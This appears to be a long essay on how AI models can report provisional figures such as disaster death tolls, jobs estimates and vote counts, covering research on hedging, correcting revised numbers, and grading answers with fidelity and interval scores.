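Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 US chatbot users a single answer about gardening, physics or medicine. On average, users rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62, a real but tiny difference. In their survey of 1,000 users, people who checked answers mostly looked online or read the sources, and asking the AI how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. Naming the producer of a figure therefore supports the kind of checking users already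 do.

A long explanation of the uncertainty may add little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but that explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change their confidence.

Hedging a correct answer can do harm. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged facts and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. The AI was always right about the facts, but its responses were either hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", neutral or emphatic. Detailed, neutral responses changed people's beliefs the most. In 19 percent of all cases, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it, and this was more likely when the AI hedged.

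*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a rough idea of the harm from hedging correct contributions. It measured how often people accepted an AI's contributions to a shared task. When the researchers hedged all the wrong contributions and no others, acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 59 to 34 percent. In a second version, only 69 percent of the hedges were on mistakes. Acceptance of the hedged mistakes fell from 57 to 41 percent, a drop that could be due to chance, while acceptance of the hedged correct contributions fell from 87 to 49 percent.

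Out of 100 hedges in the second version, 69 would be on mistakes and 31 on correct contributions. Because of the hedges, people would accept about 11 fewer mistakes and about 11 fewer correct contributions. The hedges would therefore do roughly as much harm as good, even though most of them were justified.

Marking uncertainty more precisely doesn't necessarily solve this. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking it on individual words or parts of words made people agree with an AI more often overall. Marking it on the relations between things in an answer made them click fewer links and do fewer web searches, as if they were treating the marks as a substitute for checking.

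The results of these experiments suggest that it is better to attribute the uncertainty to the figure than to the assistant. An assistant that says "The ministry is still counting" explains what is incomplete, while "I'm not sure" could make a correctly reported number look like a guess. However, none of the experiments used a figure that its producer expected to revise, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that experiments isolate one cue while real conversations contain many at once.

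### Common phrases and their faults

"At least" is right for a count that can only grow. After an earthquake, officials rarely have to remove a recovered body from the toll, so "at least 164 people have died" described the Venezuelan count well on the first morning. The wording also signalled that the number was likely to rise.

"At least" is wrong when a list of victims may contain survivors or count the same person twice. "At least 6,000" would have been a natural way to report New York's list of the dead and missing in September 2001, but it would have been more than double the final number of victims. At Urda, "at least 74" would have presented a mistaken count as a minimum. "At least" also doesn't suit a jobs estimate or a candidate's lead, because both can move in either direction.

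It is best to use "about" only for rounding. Galvão and Mitchell found that readers barely notice it as a warning of uncertainty, and van der Bles and colleagues found the same for "around" and "estimated". "About" can also mean either that someone has rounded the number or that nobody knows it exactly. "About 6,500 deaths" is a fair rounding of 6,509, but it suggests that the true toll is close to 6,500, when it could be thousands higher.

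"So far" correctly implies that a count is still growing, but it doesn't give a date. "So far, 6,125 people have died" was a fair summary of Venezuela's official toll on 3 August, but was out of date two weeks later. "By 3 August" gives the date and is only one word longer.

"Officials say" attributes a number without identifying which officials gave it. That isn't enough when officials disagree, as they did in Venezuela and at Urda. The BBC's editorial guidelines warn that early casualty estimates often turn out to be wrong, and ask journalists to either report the range when sources differ or attribute the figure to the most authoritative source.

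That advice is sound if the sources have counted the same thing and none of them has withdrawn its figure. "Between 69 and 74" would have been reasonable for Urda until the investigator corrected its number, but misleading afterwards. Such a range also differs from the interval around a GDP estimate, because nobody has worked out the chance that the true figure lies inside it.

Calling a figure "preliminary" is accurate but doesn't tell most readers what might change or when. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Public confidence and use of statistics* (June 2026) stresses the importance of clearly explaining revisions and provisional estimates, and of telling users how they should and shouldn't use a figure. "The office will update this in September, when more reports are in" is closer to that standard than "preliminary" alone.

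Where a warning appears also matters. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, judges information about uncertainty by "what is said" and "where it's said". An assistant's warning naturally belongs in the same sentence as the number or in the next one. A link isn't enough, because some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed admitted they don't open sources when they're in a hurry.

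### Three questions and nine answers

Suppose that on 25 August 2026 someone asks how many people died in the Venezuelan earthquakes. A poor answer would be:

> About 6,500 people died in the earthquakes in Venezuela.

An overloaded answer might be:

> As of 24 August 2026, Venezuela's government has reported 6,509 deaths and the Pan American Health Organization 6,301. US Geological Survey modelling gave a 43 percent chance of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths and a 38 percent chance of more than 100,000. Counts of missing people range from 157 to at least 68,900. Early casualty figures are often unreliable and may rise or fall. I can't verify these numbers myself, so I suggest checking official sources.

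A good answer would be:

> Venezuela's government had confirmed 6,509 deaths as of 24 August. The real toll is probably higher, because families still list thousands of people as missing.

The poor answer gives a running count as though it were final. Everything in the overloaded answer is defensible, but it makes the reader choose between numbers that measure different things, and its last two sentences would apply to almost any disaster. The good answer explains why the toll is probably too low and leaves out a range because no source offers a reliable one.

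On 4 December, someone asks whether the US lost jobs in November. The poor answer is short and confident:

> Yes, the US lost 6,000 jobs in November.

An assistant that tried to mention everything might write:

> Nonfarm payroll employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, compared with expectations of a 90,000 gain, according to preliminary, seasonally adjusted data from a survey of about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revised September's gain from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000. November's figure is subject to two monthly revisions, annual benchmarking and updated seasonal factors, and partly depends on a model of business openings and closures.

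A better answer is:

> It is too early to tell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, published on 4 December, shows a loss of 6,000 jobs outside farming, but about half of these estimates later change by roughly 60,000 or more.

The overloaded version lists several reasons the figure might change but leaves out what the user needs to know, which is that the loss could become a gain. The better version answers the question first, then gives the size of a typical revision, which the Cleveland Fed's record of past revisions supports. It leaves out the date of the next estimate because one more month of replies may not settle the question.

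The third question, on 2 December, is who won Ohio's 44th state House district. This answer turns a lead into a victory:

> David Fournier won by 312 votes.

This one makes the reader work through the whole story:

> On 23 November officials certified that Edward Schimmel had won by 40 votes, which triggered an automatic recount. On 1 December Lucas County announced that it had left out 2,567 early votes when rebuilding the election database. The corrected count puts David Fournier ahead by 312, a net change of 352. Recounts can change results, and late-counted ballots may differ from earlier ones. The Associated Press, the Ohio Secretary of State and local election offices have the latest information.

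A good answer takes three sentences:

> Nobody has officially won yet. Democrat David Fournier led Republican Edward Schimmel by 312 votes on 1 December, after Lucas County found 2,567 uncounted ballots. Another recount is due on 3 December.

Here the date of the next update is essential, because the user has to wait only a day. A range would make no sense, because the number of ballots isn't a survey estimate.

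### Do caveats bury the answer?

There is a reasonable case for giving only the number, since that is usually what the person asking wants. Every extra clause takes time to read. The experiments on hedging suggest that caveats can make people reject correct information, and readers may learn to skip warnings that appear in every answer.

That is a good argument against the overloaded answers, but a much weaker one against giving a date and one well-chosen caveat. The poor answer about Venezuela is 9 words long, the good one 25 and the overloaded one 76. From the good answer's 16 extra words, the user learns who counted the deaths and when, and that the count is probably too low.

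In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns that people may feel misled when estimates with major uncertainties are presented as absolutes, without a caveat.

Language models may need more caveats in some places and fewer in others. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models tended to sound decisive and hedged too little. But in the test by Cattan and colleagues, Gemini often hedged between current and outdated answers. Simply telling a model to hedge more might fix the overly decisive answers but worsen this hedging between current and outdated ones.

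If an assistant adds "this figure may be revised" to every figure, the reader also can't distinguish a growth rate that will move by a few tenths of a point from an earthquake toll that will multiply by forty. The assistant can ask whether each caveat would change what the user does or concludes. By that test, it would mention the missing people in Venezuela but leave out the survey's 121,000 employers.

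An assistant can leave other details for a follow-up question, which a newspaper can't do, but the user has to know that there is something to ask about. Even a small screen has room for "Government count, 24 August: 6,509 confirmed deaths", which gives the value, date, producer and scope in seven words.

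## What happens when a reported figure changes

A user who has read a provisional figure may later find that the producer has changed it. The user could trust the producer or the assistant less, or could keep relying on the old number. Researchers have studied both reactions, though mostly with official statements and news reports rather than assistants' answers.

### Whether a warning protects trust

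In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people a fictitious statement from a public health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. One group read it without a caveat. A second group read that the finding was uncertain, and two more groups also read a reason, such as incomplete patient records. Everyone then learned that new data did show a link. Trust in the authority held up better among people who had read about the uncertainty, and giving a reason did no apparent harm.

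Dries told Undark (*Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication*, 2024) that the setup was very artificial, and agreed that the work needed to be repeated with a broader sample, since most participants were young and educated. The authority also reversed a yes-or-no finding, which is a bigger change than most revisions.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) describes a British experiment that asked 328 people to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read that it was 60 percent effective, and half that it was 50 to 70 percent effective. Both groups then read that newer research put the figure nearer 40 percent. Trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell further among people who had read the single figure. For willingness, the difference was 0.34 standard deviations.

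The range seems to have helped even though 40 percent lay outside it. But the version with the range also gave a reason for the uncertainty and made softer promises about lifting restrictions, so those differences may explain some of the benefit.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, better isolated the effect of giving a range. Some of their 2,165 participants read that a vaccine was 90 percent effective, while others also read that the true level was very likely between 83 and 97 percent. A later update put effectiveness at 83 percent. A parallel test about serious side effects gave a first estimate of 2 in 10,000 people, a range of 1 to 6, and an update of 6. The table shows how many people said the update was about what they had expected.

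| What people saw first | Effectiveness fell from 90% to 83% | Side effects rose from 2 to 6 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 11% | 36% |
| Figure and range | 30% | 46% |
| Figure, range and reason | 32% | 48% |

The range made the bad news less surprising, and giving a reason for it added almost nothing. After the effectiveness update, people who had seen a range were also more willing to have the vaccine. After the side-effects update, that difference wasn't quite statistically significant. The range had little effect on people's ratings of the vaccine's safety or effectiveness.

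A warning could still reduce trust before any revision happens. Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans and found that emphasising the uncertainty of COVID-19 projections could erode trust in science in some contexts. However, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. A warning therefore probably reduces trust little at first and makes a later revision somewhat easier to accept. It is less clear whether that lasts, because people in these experiments saw the update within minutes. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* calls for research on longer-term reactions.

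Dries also argued in the interview that communicators should aim to be trustworthy rather than trusted. Developers of assistants have reason to take this seriously, because a warning that helps users accept late reports might also lead them to excuse a number the assistant misread.

### Six days in Arizona

In 2022, news organisations took six days to call Arizona's election for governor. Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues (2024) used that delay in an experiment with nearly 10,000 Americans, reported in *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*. "Prebunking" means giving people accurate information before they meet a misleading claim. A random half first watched a 40-second video from Arizona's Secretary of State about why accurate counting takes time. In a separate random split, half read that the call had taken six days, while the rest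 read only the election date and the winner's party. The table shows the share who then said they trusted Arizona's election results "some" or "a lot".

| | Did not read about the delay | Read about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 66.7% | 60.2% |
| Video | 69.1% | 64.1% |

Reading about the delay lowered trust by 6.5 points, although the text didn't mention fraud. The drop was 9.6 points among Republicans and 3.6 among Democrats.

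The paper's abstract says that the video more than made up for the loss, but 64.1 percent is still below 66.7. "Inoculates" also seems too strong, because the delay still lowered trust by 5 points among people who had watched the video, and Lockhart and colleagues found no evidence that the video changed the effect of the delay. The video seems to have raised trust a little in general, which is useful but doesn't specifically protect against delays.

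Nobody in this experiment saw a candidate lose a lead, as one did in Ohio's 44th district. An assistant's one-sentence note that mail ballots remain uncounted may also have less effect than a video from election officials.

### Trust in US statistics since 2025

Surveys cannot easily show how revisions affect trust. According to SSRS's *The Public's Views on the Value of Federal Statistics* (2026), the share of US adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 53 percent in June 2025 to 47 percent in March 2026. Between those dates, the BLS made large downward revisions and President Trump fired its commissioner. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) reports that measures of economic policy uncertainty rose sharply after the firing. Confidence in the federal government, state governments and the media also fell between the two surveys, so the revisions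 may have had little to do with the drop in trust.

Experts seem more concerned about how useful the jobs figures are than about whether to trust them. They told the US Government Accountability Office that the jobs report generally meets users' needs, but that occasional large revisions make it less useful for timely decisions (*Stakeholders Said Jobs Report Generally Meets Their Needs*, 2026).

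### The first number keeps its hold

People may accept a correction and still reason from the old information. Psychologists call this the continued-influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read about a fire and explosions at a warehouse, read that someone had stored flammable liquids carelessly, and later read that this was wrong. When asked what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the liquids. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that this happens even when people remember the correction or were warned about the effect.

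A number can keep influencing people's estimates after it has been corrected, through an effect called anchoring, in which estimates are pulled towards a number seen earlier. *Why retractions of numerical misinformation fail* (Stubenvoll and Matthes, 2021) tested this with inaccurate statistics in news reports. The 413 participants stayed biased towards the wrong number even when they had seen a retraction and distrusted the original claim.

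In *Learning versus Unlearning*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis found that people changed their beliefs about one-third less when an earlier piece of information was withdrawn than when they received equivalent new information. If new information would shift someone's estimate by 30 points, the matching retraction would shift it by about 20. The researchers think retractions are harder to process. This suggests that an assistant should always give the new value, which is new information ("the office now counts 4,300 homes"), rather than only retract the old one ("disregard the 4,000").

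People may keep believing an explanation after the figure it was based on has been revised. The investment website TEBI describes an experiment in which information kept influencing people after they learned it was irrelevant. A story had roughly three times as much influence as the bare information, though both effects were small. If an assistant has attributed a reported loss of 6,000 jobs to employers losing confidence, and the BLS later revises the loss to a gain, the assistant needs to withdraw the explanation as well as correct the figure.

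A correction may work better if it states the old number as well as the new one, even though repeating the old number might seem likely to strengthen it. The psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested corrections with 60 students, in an experiment described by WPSU (2017). The students read pairs of news stories in which the second story corrected the first. Some corrections gave only the new claim, some implied that an earlier claim had changed, and others stated both the old and the new claim, which worked best.

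Most of this research concerns false claims. A first release is usually an honest partial count, so people may find it easier to replace than a false claim, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

### Correcting a figure within a conversation

When an assistant finds a new value during a conversation, it should state the old figure, give the new one with its date, and explain the change. It should also mention if the change affects something the user has concluded.

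Suppose that on 20 August 2026 a user asks whether builders in the invented country finished more homes in July than in June, when the total was 4,100. The assistant answers that July was lower, at 4,000 homes, according to the office's first count of 14 August. On 16 October the user returns to the same conversation and asks for a sentence about July to put in a presentation. The assistant searches again and finds 4,150. A good reply would be:

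> The statistics office's July count, as of 15 October, is 4,150, up from the 4,000 I gave you in August. Late reports added 300 homes, and the office then removed 150 because one city had sent part of its list twice. July is now slightly above June, so my earlier comparison no longer holds. Your slide could say, "Builders finished 4,150 new homes in July (statistics office, 15 October 2026)."

If the assistant had switched from 4,000 to 4,150 without saying that the figure had been revised, the user might have put both numbers in the same presentation. Apologizing for the 4,000 would also have misled the user, because the assistant had reported the August count correctly.

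The right explanation depends on why the number changed:

| Reason | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| New reports | "The office has added reports that arrived after its first count." |
| Producer's error | "The accident investigator has corrected its toll from 74 to 69." |
| New definition | "The toll now includes indirect deaths, so it can't be compared with the earlier 64." |
| Assistant's error | "I gave you the wrong figure. The page I cited says 69." |
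| Unknown | "The ministry has lowered its figure and hasn't explained why." |

A changed figure needs the most explanation when its definition has changed. Someone who hears only that Puerto Rico's hurricane toll "rose from 64 to 2,975" could think that rescuers had found thousands more bodies. An assistant should be equally plain when it made a mistake itself, because saying "the figure has been updated" would make the mistake look like the producer's.

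The last row matters because a language model can easily produce a plausible reason for a revision. Late reports explain most revisions, but they didn't explain the change in the Urda toll. An assistant should state a cause only if the producer or a reliable report gives one.

### Scheduled revisions and corrections of error

Statistics offices treat revisions and corrections differently. They publish a scheduled revision on its announced date, even if some of the new data arrive earlier. The European Statistics Code of Practice tells them to correct errors in published figures as soon as possible and to publicise the correction.

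A statistics office may also admit an error and leave the figure unchanged. In June 2025 Britain's ONS announced that wrong data on vehicle tax had raised its inflation rate for April from 3.4 to 3.5 percent. Its policy for that index was not to revise the published rate, so the official figure stayed at 3.5. An assistant that reports only the official figure would give a number the ONS knows is wrong. It would do better to give 3.5 percent and mention the error.

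Newsrooms also distinguish updates from corrections. When a death toll rises, they usually update the article without a correction notice, because the earlier version accurately reported what officials had said. If a reporter copied the toll wrongly, the article needs a correction. The AP's standards require its journalists to label a correction as a correction, not as a "fix" or a "recast".

Editors may hesitate to publish a correction because admitting an error can reduce trust. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed with a false story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Among people who saw no correction, 63 percent later rated the claim as accurate, compared with 53 percent of those who saw an outsider question it and 19 percent of those who saw the CBC retract it. The CBC's retraction lowered trust in the broadcaster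 by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, and the outsider's post lowered it by 0.06.

Staying silent would therefore have preserved little trust in the broadcaster once someone else had noticed the problem, and it would have left most readers believing the story. The same probably applies to an assistant that has misread a number. Routine revisions should damage trust less, since they don't reveal a mistake, but the user has to be able to tell a revision from the correction of an error. Brookings' *Restoring trust in economic statistics* notes that people may not understand that agencies build early estimates from partial returns.

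### Answers the assistant can't reach again

An assistant can correct a figure it has reported only if the user comes back. By then the user may have emailed a report that the assistant drafted, or posted a screenshot of its answer.

An as-of statement can still help people who read these copies later, but only if it stays with the number. People crop screenshots and copy single cells out of tables, so the date belongs in the same sentence as the figure, or in the table's column heading, rather than in a note at the end. When an assistant drafts a long report, it can also give the user a list of the provisional figures, with the next release date for each.

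An assistant that stores notes about a user between conversations may itself reuse an old number. If its note reads "4,000 homes were finished in July", it could repeat that figure from August in November as if it were settled. A safer note would be "The user's housing report uses the first July count, 4,000, from 14 August; check for a newer one."

Scheduled checks can help with planned revisions. A user could ask an assistant to check the housing figure on 15 September and send a message if it has changed. That check would find the late reports but miss the duplicated list, unless the user also scheduled one in October. Scheduled checks would work poorly for an election, because a discovery like Lucas County's uncounted ballots can come on any day. More frequent checks would catch more of these changes, but they would use more resources and could bother the user with trivial ones. The messages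 also wouldn't reach a colleague who has only a printed copy.

A linked live value is a number in a document that software replaces whenever the source changes. The words around the number stay the same. If a report says "Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November" and the BLS later revises the loss to a gain of 20,000, the link could produce "Employers cut 20,000 jobs in November". Any recommendation based on the loss would also stay unchanged, and the updated number may use a new definition that the document doesn't mention.

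Live values can also erase the record of what people knew when they made a decision. USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst* reports that some data sources overwrite their old numbers and leave no accessible record, so its analysts sometimes have to search the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. In a report that supports a decision, it is better to keep the original figure and its date in the text and put the live value beside it, so readers can see what the writers knew and what has changed since.

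## How to grade an answer whose correct value will change

Researchers often use the answer key to a factual test for years without updating the figures copied into it. SelfAware, a set of test questions released in 2023, lists China as the most populous country. A grader using that key in 2025 would have marked the correct answer, India, as wrong.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how often this happens. They took the questions whose answers can change from five popular tests, searched the web for the current answers in July 2025 and compared those with the answer keys. The last two columns of the table show how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the key was out of date.

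| Test | Released | Outdated keys | Llama 3.1 8B wrongly marked down | GPT-4o mini wrongly marked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 12% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 11% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 9% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 14% | 22% |

Some of these numbers are probably too high. When people reviewed a sample of the searched answers, about one in ten didn't match the evidence behind it. The 64 percent for BoolQ is hard to believe because the dataset contains only yes-or-no questions, and random guesses would disagree with the key only half the time. GPT-4o mini also helped to extract the "current" answers from the search results, which may explain why its own answers matched nearly every new answer on Natural Questions. The Llama column avoids that problem and still shows about one answer in ten unfairly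 marked wrong.

Tests made for changing facts have the same problem. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three such tests and checked the answer keys by hand where leading models seemed to have failed. In 76 percent of the faulty keys they found, the correct answer had changed since the key was written.

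Some developers avoid outdated answer keys by constantly writing new questions. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) mentions several such tests, including Daily Oracle, which generates questions from each day's news. A new key is correct on the first day, but it still contains one value and nothing else.

For FreshQA, one of their three tests, Hu and colleagues told models to reply with only the final answer and to read words like "current" as referring to a given year. These instructions work for the name of a prime minister, but not for US job growth in May 2025, which had three official values between June and August of that year. A model that gives only the final answer can't say which value it means.

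### Two grades instead of one

Two grades would be fairer than one, though no published test seems to do this for provisional figures. The first, fidelity, measures whether the answer matched the figure the producer had published when the user asked, and gave the right date, scope and source. The second, foresight, measures whether the range in the answer contained the later value.

At eight in the morning on 25 June 2026, Venezuela's latest official earthquake toll was 164. Imagine two answers to a question about the number of deaths. The first is faithful:

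> Venezuela's acting president put the toll at 164 at about seven this morning. It will probably end up between 200 and 500.

The second has the better range:

> Venezuela's government has confirmed about 3,000 deaths. The toll will probably end up between 1,000 and 10,000.

Two months later the toll was 6,509. The first answer passes on fidelity but fails on foresight. The second passes on foresight but fails on fidelity because it invents a government statement. A relief planner would have been better off with the second answer's range, and a journalist with the first answer's figure. A single mark would hide these differences and what needs fixing, since better searching won't improve a bad range.

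A grader can check fidelity on the same day by comparing the answer's value, release time, scope and producer with the producer's release. These four checks are worth recording separately, because an answer with the right number and no date may have been right by luck.

Grading fidelity this way also avoids penalizing an assistant for a producer's mistake. An answer that gave both official tolls for Urda at 17:45 on 29 October would have deserved full marks. An answer of "Hubbard won" on 5 November would have failed, although it turned out to be true.

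A grader can only score how well an answer predicted a revised figure after the revision is published, and the test should specify in advance which revision will be used. For example, if an answer predicts that the number of homes finished in the invented country in July 2026 will be revised to between 4,200 and 4,400, it is correct by the total published in September (4,300) but wrong by the one published in October (4,150).

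### Charging for width and for misses

Counting how often ranges contain the later value would reward useless answers, because a range from zero to a billion rarely misses. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. For a range from $l$ to $u$ and a later value $y$, the score is

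$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,l-y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,y-u)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range, which is 0.1 for a 90 percent range. The first term is the width of the range, the second is the penalty if the later value is below the range, and the third is the penalty if it is above. Lower scores are better. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each unit by which the later value falls outside the range adds 20 to the score.

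The US payroll benchmark for March 2025 is an example. On 9 September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) gave a preliminary revision of −911,000 jobs, and in February 2026 the Bureau gave a final revision of −862,000. Suppose three assistants had predicted the final revision on the day the preliminary one came out. The first repeats −911,000. The second gives a range of 220,000 on either side of that figure, because the previous year's preliminary figure had been wrong by that much. The third gives a range of a million on either side. Numbers in the table are in thousands of jobs.

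| Answer | Range | Width | Penalty for a miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare point | −911 | 0 | 20 × 49 = 980 | 980 |
| 90 percent range | −1,131 to −691 | 440 | 0 | 440 |
| Very wide range | −1,911 to +89 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The very wide range contains the final figure but still scores worst, because the score penalizes its width of 2 million jobs. A user would have learned little more from it than that the revision was probably negative.

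It is a bit harsh to treat a bare number as a 90 percent range with no width, because the first assistant never claimed to be that sure. A weighted version of the score is gentler. With one range and a central estimate $m$, it is

$$W = \frac{1}{1.5}\left(\frac{|y-m|}{2} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,S\right)$$

For a single number given without a range, $W$ is the size of the error, which is 49 here. If the other two assistants also gave −911 as their central estimate, they score 31 and 83, so the ranking stays the same.

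One past gap is weak evidence for setting a 90 percent range, and the same rule would have missed a year earlier. The preliminary revision for March 2024 was −818,000, and the previous gap had been 119,000, which gives a range from −937,000 to −699,000. The final figure was −598,000. In thousands, the range scores 238 for its width plus 20 × 101 for the miss, or 2,258. The bare point scores 20 × 220 = 4,400, so a range can miss and still score much better than a bare point. The million-job margin, at 2,000, would have had the best (lowest) score that year, but over the two years it averages 2,000, compared with 1,349 for the narrower ranges and 2,690 for the bare points.

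The answer key must also have the right scope. Grading the March 2025 answers against the seasonally adjusted revision of −898,000 would have lowered the bare point's score from 980 to 260, making it better than the 90 percent range's score.

A fair comparison also uses answers given in the same hour. Reuters reported that, before the final release, economists had expected a cut of between 750,000 and 900,000 jobs. Scored as a 90 percent range, their forecast gets 150, far better than any answer in the table. But the economists had newer data than anyone had in September, and Reuters attached no probability to their range.

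Statisticians call the interval score "proper", which means that a forecaster does best on average by giving an honest range. Lower scores are better. Moving the upper end of a 90 percent range outwards by one job always adds 1 to the score, but it also subtracts 20 if the later value lies beyond that end. The move therefore improves the average score as long as the chance of such a value is more than 1 in 20. The same applies to the lower end, so the best range leaves out 5 percent on each side. A grade that gives credit for being close enough may not be proper. Bracher and colleagues point out that a score once used for flu forecasts, which counted predictions within a tolerance, was improper.

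The score is in the figure's own units, so a miss of 49,000 jobs would dominate any average that also included scores for death tolls. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which uses the weighted score to grade numeric forecasts by AI systems, compares systems question by question and never averages raw scores across different kinds of figure. A test of provisional figures could do the same.

### How many events a grade needs

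An assistant's calibration can only be judged over many answers. Good 90 percent ranges should miss the correct value one time in ten, so one miss doesn't show that the ranges are bad.

Ten events aren't enough to test calibration either. Suppose an assistant's 90 percent ranges contain the later value only 80 percent of the time. The assistant still has a 38 percent chance of being right on at least nine of ten events, which would make it look well calibrated. With 100 events, its chance of being right on at least 90 is less than 1 percent.

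These calculations assume that the events are independent. Asking about one earthquake on thirty successive days gives thirty answers but roughly one event, since a forecaster who underestimates the toll on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday. Races on the same election night are also related, because an assistant that misjudges mail ballots in one district is likely to misjudge them in the next. Collecting enough events can also take a long time. The payroll benchmark comes once a year, so 100 of them would take a century.

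A test can reach 100 events sooner by combining many countries and agencies. But a combined result can hide ranges that are too narrow for death tolls and too wide for growth rates, so each kind of figure needs enough events of its own. Tao and colleagues had 150 questions, at most one for each real-world event, and still couldn't reliably tell apart three of the four models in their main comparison.

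### Building the test set

Much of what such a test needs already exists, though in separate projects.

| Part | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions of figures | Archives of US economic data | Hourly records of death tolls and vote counts |
| Search results from a past hour | Recordings for prediction-market questions | Recordings made around releases of provisional figures |
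| Foresight grade | The interval score | A named later version for every question |
| Fidelity grade | Keys with a single value | Checks of date, scope and producer |
| Questions with a wrong premise | Premises with invented details | Premises with superseded figures |
| Stable figures | Ordinary factual questions | Their use as a check for needless hedging |

For US economic figures, graders can take the correct answers from archived vintages. The St. Louis Fed keeps an archive, and *Comparing with the original*, an article in the BLS's journal, describes a spreadsheet that includes the first, third and most recent payroll estimates. For disasters and elections, someone would have to save the producers' pages during the count.

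The assistant also needs to search the web as it was at the chosen hour. Telling a search engine to return only older pages doesn't work well, because websites rewrite pages and keep the original date. Tao and colleagues measured this by recording what search services returned for 60 prediction-market questions while the questions were open, then repeating the searches after the outcomes were known.

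| Search results | Questions where the results all but gave away the outcome |
|---|---|
| Recorded live (Tavily) | 10% |
| Repeated later, with Serper's date filter | 43% |
| Repeated later, with Tavily's date filter | 60% |
| Repeated later, with Exa's date filter | 92% |

The 10 percent is mostly false alarms and facts that were already public. Only 37 percent of the recorded pages had a date, and about 7 percent of those were dated after the day they were recorded.

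Leaks like these would make both grades unreliable. An assistant that found the revised figure could give a suspiciously narrow range around it, or could report that figure as the current one and fail on fidelity for a reason unrelated to its ability.

A service that stores old copies of pages is better than a date filter at keeping later information out of a test. *OWE-Bench* (2026) describes a check in which a model predicted the outcomes of 150 settled questions. With stored copies, the model did as well as the market price at the time, but with only a date filter it clearly beat the market, presumably because it was reading about the outcomes. Even with stored copies, the search order slightly favoured papers and software that became prominent later. In a test about Urda, that bias could put articles with the corrected toll at the top.

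A closed archive avoids most leaks but covers less. *Hindcast* (2026) uses a fixed archive of Reddit posts, which would seldom include a statistics office's own release. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) warns that a small frozen collection no longer resembles the web that assistants search. A compromise is to search the web and have a second model review each page before the assistant sees it. When *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compared this with a frozen archive, no model gained more than 1.5 points on the test's index from the reviewed web search, so any leaks did little to raise the scores.

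Recording the results live still seems best for provisional figures, but the recordings have to be frequent enough to keep up with the revisions. Tao and colleagues recorded every two days, which is too slow for a figure like the Venezuelan toll, which rose from 32 to 920 between the early hours of 25 June and the next day. All the assistants should also read the same recording. In the ForecastGym test, four out of five pages came from only one of the four search services, and changing the service affected a model's score more than changing the model did.

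The questions should cover economic estimates, casualty counts and vote counts, and should sometimes ask for the first release or the value on a past date. The recorded pages should also vary, because Hu and colleagues found that in two existing tests nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct one, so an assistant could succeed by always choosing the newest page. They built a harder version and gave GPT-5.4 mini different sets of pages.

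| Pages given to GPT-5.4 mini | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the correct pages | 71% |
| Plus outdated pages | 65% |
| Plus outdated pages and pages about something slightly different, often newer | 56% |
| Plus old claims with new dates, and invented claims | 43% |
| The same pages without their web addresses | 34% |

Real provisional figures have most of these traps. For example, PAHO's September report on Venezuela gives an August toll with a newer source date, so the test could use it unchanged.

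About a fifth of the questions could be about stable figures, such as Joe Biden's certified margin of 10,457 votes in Arizona in 2020. An assistant should lose marks for warning that this number may be revised. Without such questions, an assistant could score well by adding the same warning to every answer.

Other questions would contain an old number, such as "Why did the US gain 139,000 jobs in May 2025?" Hu and colleagues reproduce a grading instruction that requires an answer to identify the false premise and answer the question, if the answer key does both. An outdated figure needs a slightly different rule, because it was once correct. An answer should get full marks if it calls 139,000 the first estimate and gives the current one, but not if it calls 139,000 false.

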